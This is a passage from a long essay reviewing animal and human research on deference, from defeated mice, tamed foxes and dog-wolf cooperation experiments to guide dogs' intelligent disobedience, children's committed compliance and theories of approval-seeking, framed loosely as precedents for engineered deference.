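This result is consistent with Osakada's because the mice faced different opponents. Osakada's mice avoided the animal that had beaten them, while these mice attacked a younger stranger that had never hurt them. The same mouse could do both by following the assessor strategy from the hawk-dove game, which is to yield to stronger animals and attack weaker ones. A defeat may strengthen both tendencies. The brain regions involved also overlap. *Dynamic encoding of social threat and spatial context in the hypothalamus* reports that the same part of the ventromedial hypothalamus is necessary both for territorial attacks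 and for defence against other mice. Mojahed and colleagues found that defeat activated it too.

Losing may not be the cause of the extra aggression. Electric shocks to the feet, which involve no opponent, made mice even more aggressive than defeat did, so pain or stress could be enough. The comparison mice met no other animal during those 10 minutes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of defeat from those of any intense encounter. The mice were also all male and had spent much of their youth alone. Still, the experiment shows that a painful defeat does not reliably make a mouse generally submissive.

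Mice can also inhibit aggression without having been defeated. In experiments on aggressive mice by Annegret Falkner and colleagues, described in The Transmitter, activating one set of inhibitory neurons stopped the animals from preparing to attack, and activating another interrupted attacks already under way. Both sets became active in the presence of mouse pups. A strong animal can evidently hold back from attacking a weak one without having learned to fear it, though this restraint does not amount to letting the pups decide anything.

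### What is inborn and what is learned

The basic reactions to defeat are probably inborn. A pinch activates the oxytocin cells without any fight, and artificially activating the receptor cells makes a mouse avoid others even if it has never been beaten. The habenula plays a role in giving up in both fish and mice, whose last common ancestor lived more than 400 million years ago. Faulty wiring before birth may also make adult mice slower to back down. Early experience could still contribute, since even a mouse that has never fought a stranger has grown up with littermates.

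A mouse has to learn through pain which rivals to avoid, because no gene can specify the smell of a rival it has yet to meet. At least part of this learning takes place in the hypothalamus, which Byrnes assigns to the steering subsystem, so an inborn reaction can become attached to an individual without any elaborate concept of that individual. Likewise, stable ranks appeared in Nelson's groups only after the mice had fought.

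From being hurt, a mouse would learn nothing about a superior that had never hurt it, and it would learn to avoid any animal that had, whatever that animal's rank. It is also not known how long a loser would keep avoiding the winner after becoming the stronger of the two, because none of the avoidance experiments tested this. Habit might keep the loser away for some time. In an actual contest, hunger can make a zebrafish more likely to win without making it stronger.

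## Has deference to humans been bred into animals?

Domestication is the nearest thing in biology to designing an animal's attitude to humans, because for thousands of years people who keep animals have influenced which ones breed. They want animals that accept them from the start and do as they wish, whereas a mouse has to be hurt before it learns which rival to avoid.

### Breeding foxes for tameness

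In 1948 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev lost his post at a fur-breeding laboratory because he would not give up orthodox genetics, which the state then opposed. In 1959 he became director of an institute in Novosibirsk, Siberia, and began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox. He wanted to know whether selecting for behaviour alone could produce the changes seen in domestic animals. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the work after he died in 1985.

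*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how experimenters tested and graded pups for selection. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The pup took the test once in a cage and once loose among other pups, where it could approach either the person or another pup. The experimenters repeated this every month until the pup was six or seven months old, and graded it when it reached sexual maturity.

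| Class | Behaviour towards the experimenter |
|---|---|
| **III** | Flees, or bites when stroked or handled |
| **II** | Allows stroking and handling, but shows no friendliness |
| **I** | Wags its tail and whines |
| **IE, the "domesticated elite"** | Seeks contact, whimpers for attention, sniffs and licks |

In the years before Trut wrote, no more than about 5% of male foxes and 20% of females became parents. The researchers did not train the foxes, which lived mostly in cages and had only brief contact with people, so any change in the line would have to come mainly from breeding.

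The foxes changed quickly enough that the researchers had to add the elite class in the sixth generation. Elite pups made up 18% of the total by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70–80% after 30 to 35 generations. Trut's group estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes react to people. If parents pass all of that on, breeding foxes that are 10 points tamer than average on some scale should produce pups about 3.5 points tamer than average, and these gains add up over generations.

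Ordinary farm fox pups begin to show fear at six weeks of age, but pups from the selected line began at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, the selected foxes' resting blood levels of stress hormones were just over half those of a comparison group, and by about the thirtieth generation they had halved again.

### Foxes from Prince Edward Island

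*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the late 1800s. In 1928 one of these farms, on Prince Edward Island, supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia. All 24 foxes from the experiment whose maternal DNA researchers analysed had Canadian ancestry. Popular accounts nonetheless describe Belyaev as turning wild foxes into pets within ten generations.

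The Canadian foxes were unusually friendly, and a photograph from 1922 shows a breeder holding one in his arms. Lord and colleagues found no sign that farmers had selected for friendliness on purpose, but experts at the time believed that docile foxes had more young. If so, Belyaev was selecting for friendly tendencies already present in the population, which would explain his quick results. His attempt to do the same with wild river otters ended because few bred in captivity.

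Trut had acknowledged that the founders were already tamer than wild foxes, though she did not mention Canada. The criticism is more damaging to Belyaev's other claim, that selection for tameness also produces floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. Several of these traits had already appeared on the Canadian farms. They also occurred in a line of foxes that the Russian researchers bred for aggression, according to *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*.

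The change in behaviour is harder to dismiss. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the original foxes reacted to people with fear, aggression or both, and only a few were calmer and more curious. Selection made this rare temperament common, but the experiment does not show how long it would take to create it from wild stock.

Accounts differ on what Belyaev selected for. Lord and colleagues describe him as choosing foxes that reacted less fearfully to a hand in the cage. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, only foxes that whined and wagged their tails at a person were allowed to breed. Both descriptions can be right, because the breeders took the tamest foxes in each generation, and the standard rose from not fleeing or biting to seeking people out.

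The experiment therefore selected first for low fear and low aggression and then for friendliness, but not for deference. The test never required a fox to give up food, stop what it was doing or follow an instruction. Trut called the foxes eager to please, but she described a desire for attention. Their whimpering and licking resemble the active submission of wolves, but a fox can greet a person this way and then do as it likes. The foxes that she and others raised as pets were "as devoted as dogs but as independent as cats". Selection had not made the animals meek in general either, since pups snarled fiercely at one another while competing for a handler's attention.

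### Three accounts of the dog

Dogs are a harder case because nobody recorded how they became domestic, more than 15,000 years ago. Researchers have to infer what domestication changed by comparing dogs with wolves, and the comparison is fair only if both were raised the same way. Much of the evidence comes from the Wolf Science Center in Ernstbrunn, Austria, where staff hand-raise wolves and mixed-breed dogs and keep them in small packs with daily human contact.

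Range and Virányi (2015), in *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation*, argue that wolves were already tolerant and attentive to others, since they hunt, defend territory and raise pups together. This challenges the account that domestication made dogs better at cooperating by making them more tolerant and attentive than wolves. In one of their experiments, a familiar person either hid a dead chick in one of three places in a meadow or only pretended to. Wolves distinguished the two cases as well as dogs did. On their view, dogs only had to lose their fear of people more easily and didn't need new skills to work with them.

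A second account, the hypersociability hypothesis, is that dogs have an exaggerated desire for social contact. Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues supported it in 2017 with evidence from a stretch of DNA that is partly missing in people with Williams-Beuren syndrome, which causes intellectual disability, anxiety and unusual eagerness for company. According to *WBSCR Locus*, a 2025 review by Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues, an earlier comparison of more than 48,000 genetic markers in dogs and wolves had found signs of selection near one gene in this stretch. A closer search found 89 larger differences in the DNA, four of which were associated with how much attention dogs paid to social stimuli.

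Dogs do not have the human syndrome. Their four variants are insertions of mobile DNA, which can alter the activity of nearby genes, whereas people with the syndrome have lost genes. Mice with the human deletion are also unusually sociable, which makes a link between this region and sociability more plausible. Tandon, Ressler and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Homozygosity for Mobile Element Insertions Associated with WBSCR17 Could Predict Success* that some of the dog variants could help predict which dogs will complete assistance training.

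Friederike Range and Sarah Marshall-Pescini, who study dogs and wolves at Ernstbrunn, have criticised the design of the genetic studies. Such comparisons are generally difficult because dogs and wolves differ in many genes and habits. A variant common in dogs will tend to accompany any doglike behaviour, whether or not the variant causes it.

Dogs' behaviour is another reason for doubt. In *Differences in dogs' and wolves' human-directed greeting behaviour* (Capitain, Wirobski and colleagues, 2025), 11 dogs and 11 wolves each met two people through a fence, one a trainer they had bonded with and the other merely familiar. The dogs stayed closer to people than the wolves did, but both species preferred the trainer. If dogs loved company indiscriminately, as people with the syndrome do, they would not show this preference.

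The third account, the deferential behaviour hypothesis, is that after dogs had lost much of their fear, selection favoured those that yielded to people, because this prevented fights over food and made dogs safe to live and work with. People may have got rid of dogs that challenged them. Deference might also have begun among dogs. Wolves depend on their pack for hunting and tolerate subordinates at a kill, whereas dogs spent much of their history scavenging for food that one animal could monopolise. A subordinate dog often stays away from food if a dominant dog is present, and it may treat a person as an especially dominant dog.

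Several observations fit this third account. In the greeting study, dogs more often held their ears down or rotated them, while wolves more often pointed theirs forward. Other studies have linked the dogs' ear positions to submission, stress or uncertainty. But the people smiled more at the dogs and made livelier faces, which may have caused some of the difference. Hand-raised dogs have also been more willing than wolves to let go of something when a person asks. Ujfalussy, Virányi and colleagues (2020) examined this difference in *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs*. The three accounts are compatible, since a dog could be cooperative, sociable and deferential at once.

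### Wolves lead and dogs follow

The deference hypothesis came from an experiment by Range, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2019), in *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans*. They gave 15 wolves and 12 dogs a task in which two partners must pull opposite ends of a rope at the same time to bring a tray of food within reach. If only one partner pulls, the rope comes loose. Each animal worked with a trainer it knew well, who did not speak, gesture or look at it.

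Over 36 trials per animal, the wolves succeeded 61.5% of the time on average and the dogs 49%, but the statistical analysis found little effect of species. Both did worse when the trainer reached the tray first and took the end the animal preferred. The animal then had to use the other end, because the trainer stopped cooperating if it took hers. Fourteen of the 15 wolves stole the end she was holding at least once, but only two of the 12 dogs did. The dogs were still no better than the wolves at switching to the free end.

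Range and colleagues next placed two trays 10 metres apart and tested seven wolves and seven dogs that had mastered the first task. The trainer chose the first tray, and the two species followed her there about equally often. She then waited five seconds before going to the second tray, unless the animal set off first. Wolves set off first in 60% of trials and dogs in 35%. When the trainer led, dogs followed closely in 70% of trials and wolves in 42%. Wolves obtained the food from both trays in 76% of trials and dogs in 67%, again without a clear difference between the species.

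Cooperation evidently does not require deference, because the wolves cooperated at least as well while taking the lead. It is less certain that the dogs were deferring. A dog that waits five seconds may be slower to see what comes next, or may depend more on a predictable partner. Range and colleagues considered this, but in a follow-up study dogs judged as well as wolves when they needed a human partner. The rope test is better evidence of deference, since dogs that wanted the food left the trainer's end alone. But stealing that end never brought a reward, and the wolves did it less as the sessions went on. The dogs may have learned not to steal it earlier in life, or they may not have needed to learn.

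### A tug of war over food

A dog that approaches a person in a friendly encounter may want company or may be complying with what the person wants. Capitain, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2026), in *Deference or sociability?*, tried to separate these motives by starting a mild quarrel between the person and the animal. The quarrel should not deter dogs that approach people purely for company, but dogs that want to avoid conflict with a superior should pull less when the person objects, and less than wolves do.

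The researchers tested 11 dogs and 12 wolves at Ernstbrunn. A thirteenth wolf was too afraid of the apparatus to be tested. A box with food on a sliding board stood outside the fence. The animal could pull the board in with a rope, and a trainer could pull it the other way through a pulley that gave her the advantage. The trainer had either raised the animal or worked with it for at least half its life. Before the tests, each animal practised until it could take the food reliably and had seen that the trainer could take it too.

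Each animal then had five sessions at least five days apart, and each session had five trials.

1. In two warm-up trials, the trainer stood by quietly and the animal pulled in the food.

2. In one calm trial, she held her rope and looked friendly. Either she let the animal have the food, or she took it before the animal arrived and pretended to eat it.

3. In two conflict trials, she leaned forward with an angry expression and loudly told the animal to go away. If it pulled, she pulled back for three seconds. The animal was due to win one of these contests and the trainer the other.

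After each calm or conflict trial, the trainer stood at the fence for two minutes while a camera recorded the animal. Because of the problem in the greeting study, the researchers also measured the trainers' behaviour. Their voices, posture and gaze did not differ between the species, but they pulled longer against wolves, apparently because the wolves would not let go.

| | Dogs compared with wolves | What it suggests |
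|---|---|---|
| **Pulling in calm trials** | No clear difference | Similar interest in the food |
| **Pulling during a conflict** | Less | Deference |
| **Abandoning the task during a conflict** | No difference | Not what deference predicts |
| **Reaching the rope** | Faster, with or without an earlier conflict | Not what deference predicts |
| **Wagging, gazing and staying near the trainer** | More, with or without a conflict | Sociability |

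The difference in pulling was only just statistically significant, but it is still the most direct evidence in the study, because an animal that pulled was trying to get food despite the trainer's objection. Dogs also dropped the rope and picked it up again more often than wolves, though they did so in the calm trials too. Only dogs ever refused to return to the apparatus for the second conflict, and this happened three times.

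Capitain and colleagues suggest that the dogs let go because they were responding to conflicting human wishes. People had trained them to pull the rope, and an open door was their signal to begin, but a person was shouting at them to stop. A dog that ran up quickly and then pulled half-heartedly might have been trying to comply with both. Dogs give up sooner than wolves on many difficult tasks, which might explain why they let go, but the researchers point out that dogs in an earlier study kept trying for about 30 seconds, far longer than this tug of war.

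The conflicts may also have been too mild. The trainers avoided screaming and sudden movements to preserve the animals' trust. Signs of stress or submission, such as licking the nose or crouching, were no more common during conflicts than during calm trials. Both species wagged their tails more during conflicts. They also approached the trainer slightly faster after the second conflict, possibly to make peace, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

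With so few animals, all with an unusual upbringing, the study could have missed small differences or found some that do not hold for other dogs. The trainer could always win the tug of war, so a dog that let go may have been deferring to her wishes or recognising that it would lose. A stronger conflict between dog and trainer would not remove this ambiguity. A better test would use dogs with no earlier training to pull and let them win easily.

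### Guide dogs that refuse

A guide dog must sometimes disobey. Suppose a blind woman at a kerb hears no traffic and tells her dog to go forward, but the dog sees a car approaching. If it obeys, both may die. The Seeing Eye, founded in 1929 as the first guide dog school in the United States, wanted dogs to refuse such commands and called this "intelligent disobedience". *Cocreating guide dog partnerships* (Pemberton, 2019) reconstructs the school's methods from lectures that its head trainer, Jack Humphrey, gave in the 1930s.

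The school used German shepherds. The German trainer Konrad Most had taught dogs of this breed to obey unconditionally by making them afraid, but Humphrey thought fear would ruin a guide dog. His instructors spent the first week playing with the dog, feeding it and letting it get used to their voice and touch, before teaching any guiding. They later gave commands such as "forward" and "left" in a warm tone, so that the dog would treat them as requests to carry out if doing so was safe.

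The dog also had to learn that avoiding danger was its own job. To prepare to teach this, instructors spent the first month of their own training blindfolded, day and night. Afterwards they could see, but had to act as if they could not. If the dog failed to stop at a kerb, the instructor stumbled over it. If the dog passed too close to a pedestrian, he walked into the pedestrian. Turning his shoulder to avoid the collision would have moved the harness, and the dog might have learned to react to that warning, which a blind handler would not give, instead of to the obstacle.

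The instructor praised the guide dog's safe decisions and scolded its mistakes, and after a scolding he set it an easy exercise to restore its willingness. After saying "forward", he had to wait until he felt the harness pull. Humphrey considered a dog unsafe if it waited for the person to move first, because that left the decision to someone who could not see. By the end of training, the dog treated the command as only a proposal to move and decided for itself whether the way was clear.

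Humphrey believed all this depended on the dog's attachment to its handler, and that one loss of temper could undo months of work. The attachment therefore had to pass from the instructor to the new owner. Owner and dog slept in the same room and spent their days together, while the instructor stopped touching the dog or speaking to it. When something went wrong, he told the owner to correct the dog rather than doing it himself.

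Pemberton describes traffic accidents as rare but gives no rate, so it is hard to say how often intelligent disobedience fails. He also warns that the lectures describe an ideal. If a dog and owner were no longer safe together, the school retrained the dog or the owner, and retired the dog if retraining failed.

A guide dog that refuses to step in front of a car disobeys an order but serves the purpose behind it. The dog still accepts correction, and its training school can still retrain or retire it, so it is one of the clearest examples of an animal that combines disobedience with something like corrigibility. It also knows more about the street than its handler does and uses that knowledge for the handler's benefit. But the handler gives the directions, and the dog decides only whether they are safe to follow.

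### When nobody is looking

A guide dog works for someone who cannot see what it is doing. Many pet dogs behave worse when a person cannot see them. In 2003 Josep Call, Juliane Bräuer and colleagues reported an experiment in which a person forbade 12 dogs to take a piece of food. In some trials she went on watching, and in others she left the room, turned her back, closed her eyes or busied herself with something else. When she watched, the dogs took less food and approached it less directly, as if they had not given up on it.

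Juliane Kaminski and colleagues varied the lighting in a similar experiment, published in 2013. Dogs stole more forbidden food when the food was in the dark. Lighting the person made no difference, so the dogs were not simply reacting to the sight of her. When dogs were alone, they approached lit food faster, which rules out a general dislike of lit food. Dogs may therefore take account of whether a person can see the food, though this does not prove that they understand what she knows.

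These dogs resemble the subordinate chimpanzees that went for food hidden from a dominant one. The prohibition affected when the dogs took the food, but it did not stop them wanting it. A dog could pass a test of obedience in front of its owner and fail it once she had left. A trainer was always present in the string-pulling and tug-of-war experiments, so they did not test whether dogs still defer when the person is gone.

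Breeding has not stopped dogs from biting either. A telephone survey that Julie Gilchrist and colleagues published in 2008 suggested that dogs bite about 4.5 million people a year in the United States, and that roughly one in five victims needs medical attention. These bites are not necessarily acts of defiance, since a frightened dog may bite a stranger and a dog in pain may bite the owner it normally follows. But a person who relies on an animal's deference needs it to hold even when the animal is frightened or in pain, and selection for friendliness does not guarantee that.

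### Who controls the food?

When a German shepherd obeys its owner, it is deferring to someone who is far more powerful in most respects, even if it could seriously injure her. She controls its food, when it goes outside and its chances of breeding, and other people will help her if it attacks. The psychologist Clive Wynne calls this position "super-dominance" and suggests that dogs' sensitivity to rank helps explain why they accept human leadership so readily.

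The fox breeders had even greater control. They kept the animals in cages, decided which ones bred, and for years paid many of their costs by selling the pelts of culled foxes. They also had to keep selecting, and by early 2017 the line had reached 58 generations, according to Trut in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Captivity itself can impose strong selection. Of 50 river otters that Trut's group caught in the wild, only eight contributed young to the next generation.

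Range and Virányi cite estimates that 76% to 83% of the world's dogs roam freely, living in groups more or less independently of people. If deference to humans is inborn, these dogs should show it even towards a person who has never fed or punished them. The animals at Ernstbrunn cannot show whether it is inborn, because the people they deferred to had raised them and controlled their food.

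## Do humans have an inborn drive to defer?

A small child defers to parents who feed her and can punish her, much as the dogs at Ernstbrunn deferred to the people who had raised them. But people also defer to those who have no such power over them. An amateur violinist will change the way she holds her bow because a famous player suggests it, though he could not punish her for refusing. If this willingness to defer is inborn, it would be a more useful precedent for engineered deference than an animal's fear of a stronger rival.

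### Why people defer to the skilled

In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished two sources of rank. Dominance rests on the ability to threaten or harm, and humans share it with many animals. People grant prestige freely to those whose skill or knowledge they value, and Henrich and Gil-White thought it was probably unique to humans.

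Their explanation is that people live by skills that build up over generations, so natural selection favoured learners who could pick out the most successful people and copy them. Copying a good hunter takes time, because his success may depend on how he makes his bow, how he tracks his prey, or how well he sleeps. A learner who defers to him, by helping and flattering him, gets to spend more time with him in return. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich add in *Dominance in Humans* that people admire prestigious individuals and seek their company, but fear dominant ones and avoid them.

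Learners often can't judge skill directly, since even a good hunter has bad months. Henrich and Gil-White suggested that they watch whom other people watch. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) describes a test by Atkisson and colleagues, in which people playing a computer game designed arrowheads and could copy one another's designs. Players tended to copy the designs that others had looked at for longest. When the game later showed each design's score too, they relied on viewing time about as much as on the score, although viewing time was unrelated to success. They may have kept up a habit from the earlier rounds. Still, people who defer to whoever attracts attention will sometimes defer to someone unskilled.

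Outside the laboratory, prestige partly reflects skill. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, the most respected hunters shot more accurately, pulled stronger bows and knew more animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Hunters' prestige rose with age and then fell, as their hunting success did.

People can also keep admiring a skill after it stops bringing influence. When von Rueden and colleagues studied the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, villagers still respected good hunters, but hunting had become less important in the village. Being a good hunter gave a man no extra influence when the community met to settle a dispute, whereas schooling and fluent Spanish did. A supervisor would need influence over what others do, which admiration did not secure for the hunters.

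The theory similarly implies that a pupil who overtakes her teacher may remain grateful but no longer has a reason to defer in exchange for lessons. Prestige works without threats, and it can influence people in private. The violinist, for example, will probably keep her new bow hold when she practises alone. But prestige gives people no reason to defer to someone less capable than themselves.

### Fear of the strong

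Babies recognise dominance before they can talk. According to Zeng and colleagues, infants aged 6 to 10 months expect the larger or stronger of two characters to get its way. Before their first birthday, they also seem to infer that if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. The ability appears so early that it is probably at least partly inborn. However, expecting a smaller character to defer is different from wanting to defer.

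Toddlers don't behave as if they were born meek. Physical aggression peaks at age two or three, and children as young as two form linear hierarchies, which a few very aggressive children maintain by force or threats. From age four or five, physical aggression declines and prestige gradually becomes more important. Five-year-olds in Britain and China already linked prestige with being liked and dominance with being feared, but they sometimes confused prestige with dominance, which ten-year-olds almost never did.

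Researchers disagree about how much dominance still matters among adults. In a survey across many countries, Durkee and colleagues found that people thought the ability to harm others added little to a person's influence, once the ability to benefit them was taken into account. Cheng and colleagues objected that some translations used words for "reputation" or even "prestige" in place of "influence". When they reanalysed the answers, they found that dominance did matter, though less than prestige.

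### Shame and embarrassment

Some human displays look like inherited submission. Zeng and colleagues compare the lowered posture of a person who feels shame with the crouching of other primates, and report that it can signal pure subordination, especially outside Western societies. The best evidence that the posture is inborn comes from a 2008 study of judo athletes by Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto. They reported that athletes blind from birth, who could not have learned the posture by watching others, slumped their shoulders after losing a match much as sighted athletes did.

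The clinical psychologist Paul Gilbert regarded shame as an evolved submissive response. On his account, a person who senses that others look down on her makes herself small and looks away, which signals that she won't challenge them and so reduces the risk of attack. Dacher Keltner made a similar case for embarrassment. In 1995 he described how embarrassed people typically look down, try to suppress a smile, turn their heads away and often touch their faces. He compared this sequence with the appeasement displays of other animals.

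Whether the display appeases depends on the people who see it. In 1982 Gün Semin and Antony Manstead showed volunteers a film of a shopper knocking over a supermarket display, and the volunteers liked him better if he looked embarrassed. This supports Keltner, although the volunteers had no reason to attack the shopper.

Byrnes suggests in *Social drives 2* (2025) that covering the face or looking away when embarrassed may be only a side effect of trying to make another person's disapproval hurt less. In his explanation, disapproval hurts most during eye contact because eye contact raises arousal in both people. He leaves open whether the reaction is instead innate in its own right or cultural. His explanation fits the averted gaze better than the slumped shoulders of athletes blind from birth.

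Even if the displays are inborn, they involve little deference. A manager who calls one of her employees by the wrong name may blush. She admits a mistake and hopes for forgiveness, but she doesn't let the employee decide anything.

### Is low mood a way of giving in?

In 1967 the British psychiatrist John Price proposed that depression evolved as a form of submission. An animal that has lost rank has to stop competing, or it will be hurt again. A depressed person loses confidence, wants less and withdraws, so she doesn't keep fighting a rival who would beat her. Price, Gilbert and others later described this as an involuntary strategy for losing. Normally the mood lifts once she accepts defeat or gets away from the rival. It becomes an illness if she can do neither, for instance if her husband bullies her and she can't afford to leave.

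Some evidence fits the idea that depression evolved as a form of submission. George Brown and colleagues reported in 1995 that women in London were more likely to become depressed after events that humiliated or trapped them than after a loss alone. But bereavement, which involves no rival, can also bring on depression. Giacolini, Alcaro and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Depression in adolescence and young adulthood* that depression serves both to end a contest when defeat is predictable and to end the distress of separation from a parent or partner. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argued more broadly that low mood helps people abandon any goal they keep failing to reach. If he is right, losing to a rival is only one example of such a failure, and low mood did not evolve specifically for submission.

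Experiments on defeated rodents can't settle whether humans have an inborn drive to defer, because researchers still question whether the animals' condition is like human depression, as Giacolini and colleagues note. Researchers also disagree about whether people have an inborn system for dominance and submission. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven thought that social dominance was learned, while Giacolini and colleagues trace it to the interaction of two older emotional systems, for rage and fear.

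Depression would be a crude way to defer, because someone who loses interest in food, friends and work gives up far more than whatever was in dispute, and not to anyone in particular.

### How foragers restrain a bully

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm gathered reports from around the world which suggest that small societies without police or armies are hard for a strong man to rule. We would not expect this if people were strongly inclined to submit. As Zeng and colleagues summarise his evidence, foragers watch for anyone who gives orders or takes too much when food is shared. They begin with criticism and ridicule, and if he persists they may shun him or even kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers jointly dominate anybody who tries to dominate them.

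Success alone can arouse suspicion. Richard Lee, who lived with the !Kung of the Kalahari, said they insulted a large kill, complaining that it was thin and hardly worth carrying home. They told him they did this to keep a successful hunter from thinking of himself as a chief.

Several human inventions make such resistance easier. Language lets the others plan together, and a poisoned arrow makes even the strongest man vulnerable. People can also leave, because marriage and gift exchange give them relatives and friends in other bands. A bully who backs down is therefore yielding to a stronger group, as the hawk-dove model would predict.

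Boehm thought that people inherit tendencies both to dominate and to submit, along with a resentment of being dominated that leads them to band together. This restraint on dominance is far from complete. Zeng and colleagues cite a survey of traditional societies in which coercive authority contributed to leadership in 59% of cases. Foragers have to stay constantly vigilant to preserve their equality, which suggests that a drive to dominate is at least as natural to humans as a drive to defer.

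### Children alone with forbidden toys

Willing deference should be easiest to find in young children, because they are weaker than their parents and depend on them. In *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001) followed about a hundred children in Iowa from 14 to 45 months of age. They distinguished committed compliance, in which a child embraces what her mother wants and carries on without reminders, from situational compliance, in which she cooperates half-heartedly and stops when her mother stops supervising.

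The researchers had each mother ask her child to tidy up a large number of toys. In a second situation, she told the child not to touch some very attractive toys on a low shelf. Observers classified the child's behaviour in half-minute periods, counting periods near the shelf only if the child paid attention to the forbidden toys. Most of the remaining time in the table was spent on various kinds of non-compliance.

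| | At 14 months | At 45 months |
|---|---|---|
| **Tidying, committed** | 14% | 29% |
| **Tidying, situational** | 14% | 32% |
| **Forbidden toys, committed** | 40% | 85% |
| **Forbidden toys, situational** | 9% | 4% |

Children found it much easier to hold back from something pleasant than to keep doing something dull. Even at nearly four, they tidied up willingly less than a third of the time.

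The mother then left the room. The child stayed for eight minutes with the forbidden toys and a boring sorting task. After the first minute, a stranger came in, played with three of the toys and left. At the two older ages, the child also had five minutes to finish the tidying alone.

Committed compliance, but not situational compliance, predicted how well children kept to the rules when alone, both at the same age and later. The link was specific to the task, so a child who willingly left the toys alone in front of her mother tended to do the same in private, but was not necessarily willing to tidy up. The link also held after the researchers controlled for how forcefully each mother used her power. A child's behaviour under supervision therefore helps predict her behaviour when alone, if one looks at how she complies as well as whether she does.

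The study does not prove that willingness caused the good behaviour. Fearful children showed more committed compliance, mainly with prohibitions, so fear may explain some of the restraint, and the mother was just behind a door. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* warns that a child's reasons for complying can be hard to judge. The two ways of complying also may not be fixed traits. *From compliance to self‐regulation*, using data on 1,364 American children, describes situational compliance as a stage on the way to committed compliance.

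Kochanska and colleagues found only modest signs that committed compliance extends to other adults, and they did not test whether children would accept a change to a rule. A child who has made a rule her own behaves well without supervision, but she may be hard to correct. She may defend the rule against the person who taught it to her, as when a four-year-old scolds her father for crossing the road on a red light.

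### The pleasure of being thought well of

According to Byrnes, a child takes on her mother's wishes as her own because she enjoys her mother's approval. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides the rewards we get from other people's feelings into four types, depending on whether we see the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about us.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about me |
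|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I enjoy her happiness and dislike her suffering | Approval Reward: I enjoy her good opinion and dislike her disapproval |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I enjoy her suffering | Provocation Reward: I enjoy picking a fight with her |

All four come from a single hypothetical circuit, which Byrnes describes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Suppose a teacher looks up from a pupil's essay and smiles.

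1. Inborn detectors in the pupil's brainstem respond to the teacher's face. Through learning, the mere thought of a person comes to have the same effect.

2. The pupil's brain briefly stops attending to the state of her own body. Any feeling that her cortex represents at that moment is therefore likely to be the teacher's.

3. The steering subsystem converts the teacher's pleasure into a reward for the pupil. The reward is larger if the teacher matters to her, and it would become a punishment if she saw the teacher as an enemy.

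The circuit works because the pupil's idea of the teacher being happy overlaps with her idea of being happy herself, so it needs no gene for "teacher" or "essay".

According to Byrnes, Approval Reward makes people want to help their friends and idols, follow their norms and win their admiration. He believes that the desire for admiration is inborn, partly because its strength isn't proportional to how useful the admiration would be. Most people would be more pleased to learn that a film star admired them than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for them. He has also argued that some psychopaths seem to lack the desire altogether.

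Approval Reward can also work when nobody is watching, because imagining approval is itself slightly rewarding. Byrnes suspects that many people imagine approval thousands of times a day, and that this is what pride is. A person may still feel bad about a broken promise when sure that a friend will never find out, just as someone can feel nervous sitting on a sealed box with a spider inside. But he expects the effect to be small and gives reasons it may not last.

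The drive depends heavily on whose opinion a person values. A 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores 40-year-olds, so parents can lose their influence while they still control the food and the money. Disapproval also hurts less if a person stops paying attention to the critic, or comes to see her as an enemy or unimportant. Powerful people can also surround themselves with flatterers. Approval Reward could therefore survive a change in who is more powerful, but power gives a person more ways to escape disapproval.

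If Byrnes is right, humans have no inborn drive to defer as such. In *Social status part 2/2* he proposes innate drives to be liked or admired and to be feared, which lead people to seek prestige and dominance. He doubts that people have an innate drive to lead or an innate aversion to leading. On this view, people do what others want largely because they like the approval it brings.

The theory is still speculative, and the 2026 version of Byrnes's paper still has "a sketch" in its title. Byrnes is confident that the brain has inborn detectors for other people, but much less sure of the proposed circuit built on them. Nobody has identified the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies.

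One reader also objected that Approval Reward can't explain how people began to punish norm-breakers, as Boehm's foragers do. Punishing a bully wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of good values. Byrnes agreed that something else had to come first. He suggested that people initially punish anyone who makes their own lives worse, and that others learn from this anger what a person values. After that, people could punish a bully to win their friends' approval.

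### Could genes make people want status?

People often seem to want status itself, whatever form it takes. Byrnes thinks "status" is too abstract to be an innate goal, because it is a learned concept, like "my supervisor", that genes cannot specify in advance. The desire for status therefore has to develop from simpler reactions, such as how people react to a smiling face.

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* draws a different lesson. It starts from a familiar argument that evolution failed to give people its own goal. Natural selection favoured whatever spread a person's genes, but it gave people a desire for sex, which contraceptives let them satisfy without having children. According to the essay, people sometimes say that evolution could not have done better, because genes can only attach desires to things close to the senses, such as sweetness.

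The desire for status looks like a counterexample. Markers of status range from money to military success, and people will work for decades to earn a form of prestige that did not exist when humans evolved. Male sexual desire, by contrast, follows visible cues rather than fertility itself, since a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile finds her no less attractive. No set of visible cues seems to explain the desire for status, since people compete for reputation on internet forums where they never see one another's faces.

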